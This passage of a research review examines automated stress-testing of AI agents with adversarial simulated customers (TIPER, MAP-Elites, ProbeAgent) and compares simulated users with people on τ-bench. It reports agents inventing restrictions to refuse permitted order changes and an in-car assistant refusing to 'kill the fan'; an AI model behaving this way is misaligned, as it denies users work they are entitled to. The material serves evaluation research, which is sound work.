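All 12 scores fell, by a median of 16.1 points. The losses in banking, retail and airline tasks could each be due to chance, since their intervals include zero. But if the personas made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 12 falling would be 1 in 4,096. The agent also became less dependable. In telephone support, the share of tasks it solved on all three attempts fell from 70.4% to 35.2%.

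Xie and colleagues then repeated the search for six other agents in four of the settings, which makes 28 pairs of agent and setting when GPT-5.4 is included. Scores fell in all 28, by a median of 22.9 points, although 8 of the intervals include zero. The median is higher partly because the four settings include the three in which GPT-5.4 had lost most. GLM-5.2 lost only 0.8 points in mathematics, where GPT-5.4 lost 33.7.

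Much of the effect depends on which model plays the customer. When Xie and colleagues gave the telephone-support persona to DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4's loss shrank from 25.3 points to 4.3 and 4.9 respectively. In delivery it shrank from 25.0 to 12.5 and 5.8. The search had therefore found a weakness in how GPT-5.4 responds to customers played by GPT-5.4, and only part of it carried over when another model followed the same instructions. A human customer with the same habits might cause a small or large loss.

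### Fixed personas, and a search without checks

A search for difficult customers is worthwhile only if it finds more than a ready-made list would. Xie and colleagues compared TIPER with four fixed behaviours from *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025): losing patience, drifting off topic, sending incomplete messages and asking for services the agent can't provide. They also adapted PPol, the persona search from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026). PPol aims to produce lifelike and varied customers, and they gave it TIPER's goal of lowering the agent's score.

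TIPER caused the largest loss in all eight comparisons, which covered two agents in four domains. It beat the best alternative by a median of 7.5 points, but beat the impatient customer by only 1 point for GPT-5.4 on airline tasks. In 11 of the 32 tests of fixed behaviours, the agent scored higher than with the default customer. The comparison with PPol is less even, because PPol wrote a new persona for each test task, while TIPER used the single most damaging one from its ranking.

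We might expect the checks to limit how much damage the search can do, since they forbid some personas. In telephone support, removing them had the opposite effect:

| Search | Loss for GPT-5.4 | Loss for DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 25.3 points | 13.0 points |
| Without the integrity gate | 10.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Without the text checks | 4.3 points | 4.9 points |

Xie and colleagues suggest that the checks steer the search away from shortcuts that work only on particular tasks. The scoring may be another reason. Suppose an unchecked persona makes the agent fail in 50 of 100 conversations, but the customer spoiled 35 of them. Once the judges remove those 35, the agent has 50 successes in 65 conversations, or 77%, and the persona looks almost harmless. An unchecked search can therefore produce many failures that don't count in the final score. The raw success rates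 would show how much of the difference this explains, but Xie and colleagues report only the filtered ones.

### What the judges allow

The results depend on the judges recognising a spoiled task. Two human annotators reviewed 150 failed conversations that the judges had accepted, and a third person settled disagreements. They found 148 valid, one spoiled and one impossible to decide. In 143, they also identified a specific mistake by the agent. The judges seem to have accepted few spoiled conversations, at least by the standard that Xie and colleagues chose.

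The audit did not measure what share of all spoiled conversations the judges catch. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses a method that could measure this share. It plants ten defects in simulated users, such as approving broken work or ending the conversation too early, and tests whether evaluations detect them.

The standard is open to dispute. Under the rules for customer service, a customer who never mentions part of the task has not spoiled it, because people forget things. Only an active contradiction counts. Shim and colleagues are stricter and rerun any conversation in which the customer left out required information. It can also be hard to tell an omission from a contradiction. One TIPER persona has the customer say, "this is the only item I am changing in this part". The judges' instructions count it as a violation if a customer calls the lamp the only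 item to exchange when the task includes two.

A coding example shows the same difficulty. The agent had to write a function that describes the weather, and it asked in one message about temperature units, cut-off values and the length of the phrases. The customer's persona was to answer only the first or most concrete part of such a question. The customer said that the units weren't specified and asked for "a simple phrase". The agent then invented its own cut-offs, and for a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3 its program returned "freezing with a light breeze" instead of "cold and gentle". Xie and colleagues count this as the agent's failure because the customer would have given the cut-offs if asked again. That is reasonable, but the customer had already ignored a direct question about them.

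### User behaviours and agent failures

To see how the personas cause failures, Xie and colleagues collected 139 pairs of conversations. In each pair, GPT-5.4 completed a task with the default customer and failed the same task with a TIPER persona. Two judge models labelled what the customer did and, separately, what the agent did wrong. The ten user behaviours fall into four families:

| Family | Behaviours |
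|---|---|
| How the customer packages requests | Adds requests one by one; bundles several actions together; raises a condition just before the agent acts |
| Pace | Insists on one small step at a time; asks for a human |
| Sharing too little | Omits details; refers to things vaguely; verifies identity only in part; writes very tersely |
| Not correcting | Lets the agent's wrong assumption stand |

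The judges also sorted the agent's mistakes into six types, with a category for the rest. The examples here are invented, except for the third.

| Agent failure | Example in a shop |
|---|---|
| Trusts an unchecked report | Davis says the bottle hasn't arrived, and the agent doesn't look up the order |
| Commits after a partial match | It uses the order's only permitted exchange on the pet bed without asking about the chair |
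| Invents a restriction | It refuses two changes to an order although the policy permits both |
| Abandons a conditional request | Asked to return the bottle only if the money can go to her card, it neither checks nor acts |
| Assumes that it lacks a tool | It says it can't find customers by email address, although it can |
| Stops before listing all the options | It finds one order with a water bottle and never looks for another |

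The third example comes from a retail task. The customer wanted a laptop order sent to her New York address, a different laptop in that order, and a new watch from another order. With the default customer, the agent made all three changes. The TIPER persona raised the changes separately but supplied every detail before the agent acted, and approved a correct summary. The agent then said it could make only one change to the laptop order and asked her to choose. She kept the address change, so she didn't get the new laptop. The agent was clearly wrong, because the policy limits how often it can change an order's items but doesn't stop it from changing the address as well.

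Each behaviour led to more than one kind of failure. When customers added requests one by one, agents often stopped listing options too early or wrongly assumed they lacked a tool. When customers omitted details or left mistakes uncorrected, agents often trusted unchecked reports. In the delivery and travel benchmark, requests added one by one made up 54.9% of the behaviour labels in the analysis. In the customer-service benchmark, omitted details were the most common, at 28.1%.

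Xie and colleagues describe these links as associations, not causes. Another reason for caution is that they kept only pairs in which the default conversation succeeded and the TIPER conversation failed. An agent that succeeded in 78% of retail conversations regardless of how the customer behaved would also produce some of these pairs by chance. The retail mistake might therefore have occurred with the default customer on another attempt.

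### Several behaviours in one persona

The 139 failed conversations received 287 behaviour labels, or about two each. Some pairs of behaviours could cause a failure only in combination. Suppose that Davis, who has the same bottle in two orders, again asks to return "the water bottle", and the agent picks the wrong order but reads out its number. If she is vague but corrects mistakes, she notices the wrong number and corrects the agent. If she never corrects mistakes but named the right order at the start, there is no mistake to correct. If she is vague and never corrects mistakes, the agent returns the bottle from the wrong order, which is an emergent failure.

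We can't tell from TIPER's results whether this happens, because they cover only the default customer and the complete persona, two of the four conditions needed. A large loss might come from one behaviour, from several whose effects add up, or from an interaction between behaviours.

Shim and colleagues published all four conditions for GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, on 89 booking tasks from a collection called MultiWOZ and 157 tasks from τ-bench, with four attempts at each. With cooperative customers it succeeded in 92.7% and 45.5% of attempts. These are its success rates when customers showed two difficult behaviours, beside what adding the separate losses predicts:

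| Behaviours | MultiWOZ, predicted | Observed | τ-bench, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic, incomplete messages | 84.8% | 76.1% | 39.4% | 34.6% |
| Incomplete messages, unavailable services | 84.8% | 78.1% | 41.6% | 40.0% |
| Incomplete messages, impatience | 86.2% | 80.1% | 45.0% | 38.1% |
| Impatience, unavailable services | 87.3% | 82.3% | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| Impatience, off topic | 87.3% | 82.9% | 39.1% | 33.8% |
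| Off topic, unavailable services | 85.9% | 86.0% | 35.7% | 36.8% |

The multiplicative and log-odds rules give predictions within 2 points of these. On both benchmarks, five of the six pairs did more harm than any of the three rules predicts. The most striking pair was impatience and incomplete messages, which together lowered the τ-bench score by 7.4 points, although each alone lowered it by less than half a point.

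This suggests that difficult behaviours aggravate each other, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the attempts are independent, each interaction has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points on MultiWOZ and 8 on τ-bench. Only the interaction for the first pair on MultiWOZ clearly exceeds its margin. Shim and colleagues consider that combination relatively unnatural, because incomplete messages arise in typing, whereas people are more likely to drift off topic in online posts or face to face. The six results also share clean and single-behaviour runs, so an error in one run affects several pairs.

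A smaller experiment points the other way. *ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested all eight combinations of anger, impatience and vagueness on 20 shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The success rate was 58.3% with a calm, patient and clear customer, 55.0% with anger alone, 48.1% with impatience alone and 45.0% with vagueness alone. With all three it was 40.0%, higher than the additive (31.5%), multiplicative (35.0%) and log-odds (32.2%) rules predict.

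Twenty tasks are too few to be conclusive, and Wang, Peng and colleagues chose ones that personas strongly affected. They also report that impatient customers ended conversations before giving the agent the information it needed. Some of the losses may therefore come from tasks the agent could not have completed. Because a second difficulty can't make an impossible task any harder, such tasks would make the behaviours appear to offset each other.

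To separate the effects of two behaviours in a TIPER persona, a tester could write four versions of it, with both behaviours, only the first, only the second, and neither. The same model should play all four. The tests should use held-out tasks, because the search chose the full persona for its low scores on the ranking tasks, and those may have been partly due to luck. Judges would have to check that the customer kept to the task and behaved as intended in every version, because a simulator told not to correct mistakes may correct them anyway.

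Such a test would need many more conversations than Xie and colleagues ran. Three attempts at each of the 54 telephone-support tasks give 162 conversations per version. At that size, the additive interaction would have a margin of error of about 14 points, more than half the persona's entire effect. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,250 conversations per version, and a persona with three behaviours would need eight versions.

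## From found failures to a catalogue: in-car assistants and ProbeAgent

TIPER kept up to three personas during its search but sent only the most damaging one to the final test. A team repairing an agent also needs to know its other weaknesses and which inputs expose each one. Several research groups have therefore built searches for many different failures, and programs to sort them.

### Why a search returns to the same failure

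A search usually makes new tests by altering the ones that have caused the worst failures so far. Suppose Mei Davis's shop agent often fails when she misspells "bottle" and the policy page is outdated. Small variations on that test will probably make it fail too. They score higher than a test that causes a milder failure of a different kind, so the search drops the milder test. After a few rounds, nearly all the remaining tests are variations of the same one.

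*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on chatbots and in-car assistants, including two BMW systems. A test could combine a request with a style, such as slang, and faults such as missing words, fillers or similar-sounding words. One BMW prototype refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because it took the slang for a threat. The study applied faults together but did not run matched tests with each one alone, so its results cannot show whether the faults interact.

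On an open-source navigation assistant running on GPT-5, a search that rewarded only failure found 209 failures in two hours. Two searches that also rewarded difference from earlier failures found 128 and 116, and random testing found 56. Sorokin and colleagues sorted the failures into groups and drew samples of equal size from each method. Averaged over five systems, the failure-only samples contained 72% of the groups, compared with 77% and 78% for the other two searches and 78% for random testing. This modest difference might be even smaller over the full two hours, because the failure-only search finds more failures in total.

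### One best example per cell

MAP-Elites prevents one kind of failure from crowding out the rest by making each test compete only with similar tests. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, developed it for problems such as robot design. Applied to Davis's return, it works like this:

1. Choose a score, here the number of failures in ten attempts.
2. Choose descriptors and divide each into ranges. Three typo rates and three states of the policy page give a grid of nine cells.
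3. Run some random tests and put each in its cell. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
4. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its test and change the copy.
5. Run the changed test and find its cell. If the cell is empty or holds a test with a lower score, the new test goes in. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until time runs out.

The results below are invented to show how the first few tests might go. The correct page stays in the shop's library in every test, so the task is always solvable.

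| Test | Cell | Failures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: random | No typos, outdated page | 2 | Fills the cell |
| B: random | Few typos, correct page | 1 | Fills the cell |
| C: B with an outdated page | Few typos, outdated page | 3 | Fills the cell |
| D: C with "bottle" misspelt instead of "return" | Few typos, outdated page | 7 | Replaces C |
| E: D with more typos | Many typos, outdated page | 6 | Fills the cell |
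| F: A with a different outdated rule | No typos, outdated page | 1 | Discarded |

A search for the single worst test would drop E because D scores higher. MAP-Elites keeps both, and might end with this grid:

| | Correct page | Outdated page | Irrelevant page |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typos | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Few typos | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Many typos | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Each cell of the grid holds a different test, with different words misspelt and different rules out of date, so the cells are not matched runs. This weakens the evidence that a few typos and an outdated page interact strongly, even though the grid has seven failures where adding the separate losses predicts three. Luck also inflates the scores. If the search tries 20 tests in one cell and each has a true failure rate of 20%, there is a 92% chance that at least one fails four or more times out of ten. A tester should rerun the tests that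 failed most often before trusting their scores.

Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may stay empty because no such test exists or because the search never found one. They also say MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a tester can move directly from cell to cell. The shop can set both the typo rate and the policy page, so it could try many messages in each of the nine cells. The method is more useful for descriptors that depend on how the conversation goes, such as whether the agent transfers the customer to a human.

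### Drivers who try one strategy after another

In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method to make a search cover different failures. A language model played a driver who typed requests to a prototype assistant. The simulated driver had five strategies: changing the subject and returning to it, making ambiguous requests, adding conditions one by one, asking for something dangerous, and demanding several stops with tight deadlines. Each strategy targeted a particular failure, and once that failure occurred, the program dropped the strategy and moved on to the others.

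In one example, the driver asks for a toll-free route to Marienplatz in Munich, and then asks to avoid highways as well. The assistant keeps proposing the A9 motorway.

Negi and colleagues tested the assistant with six models. It failed in 82.7% of 2,895 guided conversations, compared with 19.2% of 5,655 in which the simulated driver had no strategies. Guided conversations also contained 2.96 times as many types of failure on average. The program completed fewer guided conversations in the same time, so the number of distinct failing conversations rose less sharply than the failure rate, from 1,084 to 2,394. That number is a fairer measure of what guidance adds to a test of fixed length.

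Apart from the strategies, guided conversations could last ten turns instead of eight, and some of the guided drivers were impatient, whereas the unguided driver was always neutral. The guided requests were also harder. The judge found poor planning in 62.3% of guided conversations and 0.6% of unguided ones, which is unsurprising because only the guided driver had a strategy of demanding complicated routes. Negi and colleagues describe no check, such as TIPER's integrity gate, that an assistant could have met all the demands.

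Guided conversations produced more failures than unguided ones, but apparently not new kinds. When Negi and colleagues grouped the failing conversations, the unguided ones covered 99.0% of the groups and the guided ones 96.9%. There were only about two to four groups per model, so the comparison is coarse. The strategies combine faults in the user's words, and without separate tests of each fault, the results can't show whether the faults interact.

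### What the judge counts as failure

A language model, GPT-5-mini, decided which conversations failed. It rated the assistant from 0 to 2 on following instructions, handling context and ambiguity, planning, and safety. With T as the share of the driver's goals that the assistant completed, the score was

C = (sum of the four ratings / 2 + T) / 5,

and a conversation failed if C was below 0.75. An assistant with full marks on all four ratings would pass with 0.8 even if it completed none of the goals. One that completed every goal but got three ratings of 1 and one of 2 would fail with 0.7. The 82.7% is therefore a measure of conversation quality, and isn't comparable with τ-bench's failure rates, which depend on the final state of a database.

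The judge agreed with twelve human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. But the annotators rated only 37 conversations, all from the guided framework. They rated the four qualities and goal completion, but not the failure labels for individual turns, which the figure of 2.96 depends on.

### Tree search over prompts and sensors

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues searched combinations of faults more systematically. They tested small language models that decide when a simulated car should change lane, accelerate or slow down. They varied whether the prompt asked for cautious or aggressive driving, whether it included worked examples, whether its details were shuffled, and whether the sensor readings contained added noise. They could also hide any of the position, speed, acceleration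 and lane readings, as long as at least one remained. This gives 15 possible sets of readings and 15 × 2⁴, or 240, settings.

Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, makes one change at a time. Each branch of the tree is a change, so a path through several branches is a combination of changes. At every new setting, the program collects five decisions from the model and scores how much they differ or how badly they would turn out. It then concentrates on branches that raised the score, but still tries some it has hardly explored.

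A tree like this can contain scores for noise alone, for a hidden speed reading alone and for both together. A test for interaction needs those three scores and the clean score, which Chakraborty and colleagues set to zero instead of measuring.

In 45% to 46% of settings in the full searches, the model's five answers included at least three different ones. In searches limited to about 60 settings, the share was 43% to 47%. A random sample of 60 settings should give about the same share, so by this measure the guidance did not help.

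### ProbeAgent

A list of failing tests doesn't explain why the agent failed. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also automated the explanation. They did not deliberately corrupt inputs, so their results are not evidence about single or combined input faults, but their method of checking explanations could be applied to both.

The program builds a new test from an existing benchmark task. It checks that a reference solution passes the test and that doing nothing fails it. The same model that built the test then reviews it in a separate session. In 1,451 rounds of building, the automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and the reviewer rejected another 638. The most common problem was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work.

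When an agent fails, a language model reads the trace, identifies the error, where it occurred and what triggered it, and proposes a correction. The program then writes sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the rest. If an agent totals a spreadsheet and stops without saving the report, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save the result.

Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations in this way. For 20 explanations, the error recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings. It recurred in a smaller share for 26 and in none for 48. The other 25 had fewer than three siblings, too few to judge. So a plausible explanation of one failure often did not predict another.

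Recurrence doesn't prove the cause either, because every sibling keeps the suspected trigger. An agent might fail to save its work in one attempt out of three, whatever the task. An error counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in any attempt, so with three attempts at each of three siblings, this agent would meet the two-thirds criterion about 79% of the time. The program would then attribute the error to a trigger that had no effect.

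### Hundreds of descriptions or a few categories

Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 explained failures across 347 generated environments and 22 combinations of model and controlling software. Each error counts separately, so one run can contribute several failures. The program sorted the failures into 565 groups and wrote 536 descriptions, each of which fitted every failure in its group and none of the most similar failures outside it. In one group, the agents transferred a customer to a human and then skipped the required closing steps. Two annotators accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones.

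They also compared the groups with eight fixed categories, using 961 of the failures. The largest category, incomplete work, contained 264 failures, which ProbeAgent had divided among 163 groups. The finer division helps with repairs, because an agent that plans a tool call without making it needs a different fix from one that fails to save a file.

However, 361 of the 565 groups contain a single failure, so most describe an incident rather than a pattern. The number of groups also depends on how different the program requires them to be. The 961 failures formed 505 groups at one setting, 665 at a stricter one, and 23 with no such requirement. One of those 23 groups contained 650 failures.

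Researchers have also drawn up categories by reading traces. MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) has 14 types of failure for multi-agent systems. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses 142 failed traces from single agents to define six types, such as losing track of the current folder and breaking a business rule. A short list like this is less specific than hundreds of descriptions, but each type has enough cases for a team to see whether a repair made it rarer. That is rarely possible when most descriptions match only one failure.

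### One label for several causes

Song and colleagues label each trace by the first step that failed and was never corrected. This suits chained faults, because a wrong document can spoil every later step, but it hides any problems after that first failure.

Their own repairs exposed some of these problems. Agents working with medical records often stopped before they had found all of a patient's data. Once the tools reported how many records remained, these failures fell from 10 of 30 tasks to none, but 4 agents ran out of their token allowance, up from none. In the shop tasks, mistakes in processing tool results fell from 5 to 1, while failures to follow the user's instructions rose from none to 3.

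Song and colleagues describe the new failures as previously masked. That may be true in the shop, but in the medical tasks the repair helped cause the failures, because the agents now fetched more data than their allowance could hold.

Even the visible mistakes may not fit one label. Negi and colleagues' judge found at least three types of failure in 81.1% of guided conversations. Sorokin and colleagues' catalogue seems to contain one conversation twice, under different labels. In the "unrequested executions" example, a driver asks for a temperature of 28 degrees and two other changes, and the assistant says it has also closed the windows and turned off the headlights. The "incorrect confirmation" example has the same request and an identical reply, but the driver also complains that the windows are open and the headlights are blaring. If the two examples are the same conversation, the driver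 asked for those changes, at least indirectly, and the "unrequested executions" label is wrong.

Failures that need two faults together cause a more serious problem. Suppose the shop has 100 wrong returns. A vague request alone causes 30, an old order record alone causes another 30, and the remaining 40 need both. If the vague request always comes first, labelling by the first error assigns 70 failures to vague requests and 30 to old records. The shop would conclude that old records matter less than half as much as vague requests, although fixing either problem would prevent 70 failures.

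### An entry with several causes

A catalogue can avoid this by recording every fault present and what happens when a tester removes each one. Here is an entry for Davis's wrong return, in which the agent confused two orders for the same bottle. This time she has also made a typo.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Files a return for a bottle that she has already sent back |
| First error | In turn two, assumes that she means the first order |
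| First wrong action | Files the return after looking up that order in turn six |
| Faults in the user's words | Says "the water bottle" without naming the order; types "retrun" |
| Fault in a tool result | The order record is two weeks old |

The tester then repeats the conversation 20 times under each of five conditions. The results are invented:

| Faults present | Wrong returns |
|---|---|
| Vague request, old record, typo | 16 |
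| Vague request, old record | 15 |
| Old record, typo | 1 |
| Vague request, typo | 0 |
| Typo | 0 |

Removing the typo makes no clear difference, but removing either of the other faults prevents nearly all the wrong returns. The last row provides the last of the four conditions needed to measure the interaction between the vague request and the old record, with the typo present in all four. Adding the two faults' separate effects predicts 1 wrong return, compared with 16 observed.

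Removing one fault at a time can also mislead. If two faults are each enough to cause the failure, removing either one alone doesn't stop it and both look harmless, so the tester also has to remove them together.

Testing each fault alone is a poor substitute for testing them together, and it would miss Davis's failure. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) took this approach, switching off every difficulty except one and varying its strength. The study does give a good reason to record the strength of each fault, because a fault that does no harm at one strength may do harm at another. GPT-5.2 was almost perfect when the test moved it to a new place every ten steps, but it was less accurate at some intermediate frequencies.

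### What a full grid proves

A grid with a test in every cell can still miss most new defects. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) had a language model derive 30 requirements from an airline agent's policy and tools and write three kinds of test for each, which filled a grid of 90 cells. Yadav then introduced seven defects one at a time, and the full set of tests detected one. This is evidence about single faults in the agent's setup rather than in a customer's message.

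An average over the whole grid can hide a complete breakdown in a few cells. Yadav counted a defect as detected only if the overall pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. One defect removed the tool for cancelling reservations. Only 12 of the 90 tests involved that tool, and the agent had passed 8 of them before the defect was introduced. All 8 then failed, so the pass rate on the 12 relevant tests fell by 67 points. But those failures could lower the overall rate by only 8.9 points (8/90), which is below the threshold, so the defect was not counted as detected.

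On 50 tests written by people, the number of passes rose from 25 to 27 after the tool disappeared, although all 3 of the relevant tests that had passed now failed. Random variation on the other tests outweighed this loss. Results on the relevant tests also varied randomly, since the agent passed only 3 of 21 repeat attempts at them with the tool in place. Yadav recommends scoring each cell separately, but each cell then needs enough runs for a reliable score.

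Tests can also fill every cell in a grid and still miss a failure that the grid has no cell for. Another defect deleted the airline's rule on cancellations within 24 hours, and none of the 90 tests covered that rule. Similarly, testing the nine cells for typos and policy pages would not show how the agent handles old order records.

Repairing most of the cells does not make the rest safe either. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) applies MAP-Elites to models that grade the steps of a mathematical argument. It distinguishes cells that the search has visited, cells where the search has found a failure, and cells that a developer has repaired. In a simulation with 576 cells and known severities, the worst cell started at a severity of 1. When 96% of the cells had been repaired, the worst remaining one was still at 0.62, and with a single cell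 left it was at 0.15. The share of repaired cells limits the average severity but not the worst case.

To limit the worst case, a tester also has to know how quickly severity can change between similar tests. Shihab and Afrin prove that

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r.

Here ε is the highest severity among the tests checked after the repair, r is the greatest distance from any possible test to the nearest checked one, and L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. The limit is useful only if L is small. If distance means the number of characters changed, L isn't small for Davis's order number, because a single digit can separate a harmless typo from one that sends back the wrong item.

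## Simulated users compared with people: τ-bench and a medical trial

A grid of tests can also omit something that real customers do and simulated ones don't. In most of the multi-turn tests described so far, a language model played the customer, so its habits determined which faults reached the agent. Several studies have used people instead. The largest on τ-bench is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

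None of the studies below, which compare simulated users with people, deliberately added faults to the input. The people made their own mistakes, sometimes several in one conversation, and the studies did not vary each kind of mistake separately. The results can show which faults simulators leave out, but not whether those faults interact.

### 451 people in the customer's role

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read the instructions a simulator would normally get, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, then chatted with the agent and rated it. Three separate groups each covered all 165 of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, making 495 conversations. The same agent, running on GPT-5.2, also attempted the tasks with 31 simulators.

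The participants were paid to play customers. A real customer who is owed $54 may be angrier, know the order better or give up sooner. The participants also had the customer's details in front of them, so they had less opportunity to misremember an order number.

A quality check probably made the people look even more careful, because it screened out mistakes that a real shop would have to handle, such as a customer forgetting half of her request. GPT-5 graded each conversation on criteria that included whether the person had followed the task instructions and avoided inventing facts such as a user ID. The researchers kept only the conversations that passed. In a sample of 51, GPT-5 rejected 15, of which a researcher would have kept 6.

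### The User-Sim Index

The study combines six scores into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a simulator resembles people. The table shows three of the 31 simulators. The scores for people come from comparing the groups of participants with one another.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
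| Style | Length, politeness, use of dashes | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| Information | How much comes early, and how many ID numbers | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | Questions, hedging, certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success on easy and hard tasks | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
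| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| **Index (average)** | | **92.7** | **76.0** | **73.5** | **60.3** |

The first four scores each average several measures of behaviour. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's score is therefore 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or 6.7, whereas equal values would give 100. For outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, averaged the gaps between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people across the levels, and subtracted that average from 100.

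DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, 76.0, which is 16.7 points below people. Style (7.1 points) and ratings (3.9 points) account for about two thirds of that gap, but they may have little effect on whether the agent succeeds, since a customer's use of dashes hardly matters and the ratings come after the conversation ends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's outcomes as closely as the groups of people matched one another, yet its index was only 60.3.

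*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations and also found that a simulator's convincing style does not ensure that the agent fails as it does with people. A tester who wants to predict failure rates should therefore check the outcome score separately from style.

The index can also miss serious defects. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* planted ten defects, such as a changed goal, in simulated users, and the index's behavioural part detected none of them. The tasks were different, mostly building software and documents, and the study proposes a rival set of measures. However, the study's own comparison of average behaviour missed simulated users who left too early. Its normal simulator talked for longer than real users, so cutting the conversations short made them look more realistic.

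### Cooperation, information and errors

The separate measures say more about missing faults than the index does. Most of these figures are for GPT-4o, an older model whose behaviour the study describes in detail:

| Behaviour | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
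| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| ID numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

In one shop task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing him typed only his name and postcode, then a user ID, and later said he wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences. The person took eight turns, while GPT-4o finished in three. The agent may have caused some of the difference, because its first lookup failed with the person and succeeded with GPT-4o, although both had given the same name and postcode.

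Simulators were also less likely to complain. When the agent opened the wrong airline reservation, the person bluntly repeated that it was wrong. In the same task, GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for not knowing the right reservation and suggested going ahead with another change. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found accusatory language less often in simulated conversations, but they searched all of the customer's messages, not just those that followed an agent's mistake. Their figures therefore don't measure how customers reacted to a particular error.

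Telling a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

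### How often the agent succeeds

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Testing with that simulator would show a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode" because they volunteer information and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes.

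That is plausible, but nobody changed these habits one at a time to see whether the success rate fell. A low success rate also doesn't show that a simulated user is realistic. All four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation gave rates below 63.6%, which the researchers attributed to trouble following the task instructions.

Some of the failures in conversations with people may not be the agent's fault. If a participant forgets one of three requests, the database ends up wrong even if the agent did everything it was asked. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful. They could not see the database, so they may also have missed real mistakes.

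Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined who caused the failures in a second human study, with GPT-4o as the agent. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers:

| Source of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
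|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| Customer | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

The row for failures caused by both agent and customer is the closest these studies come to counting combined faults. Five cases against one are too few to establish a difference, and the agent's mistake may have been a reaction to the customer's, which would make the faults chained. The larger shift in responsibility from agent to customer is better supported. A team relying on simulated failures might therefore spend its time correcting the agent's execution when real customers more often need help stating what they want.

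Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it never solved with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it solved in 60% of simulated attempts.

Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. The researchers ran each task five times with a simulator, then used the same runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to calculate the simulated scores. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, and after failing them all it would probably do better in new runs with the same simulator. Because the sample contains equal numbers of tasks at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the simulated average is 50% by design. The average with people in the United States was 45.2%,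 so the overall gap was only about 5 points.

That average combines groups with different success rates. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A simulator that matched the average customer would still overstate how well the agent serves speakers of African American Vernacular English.

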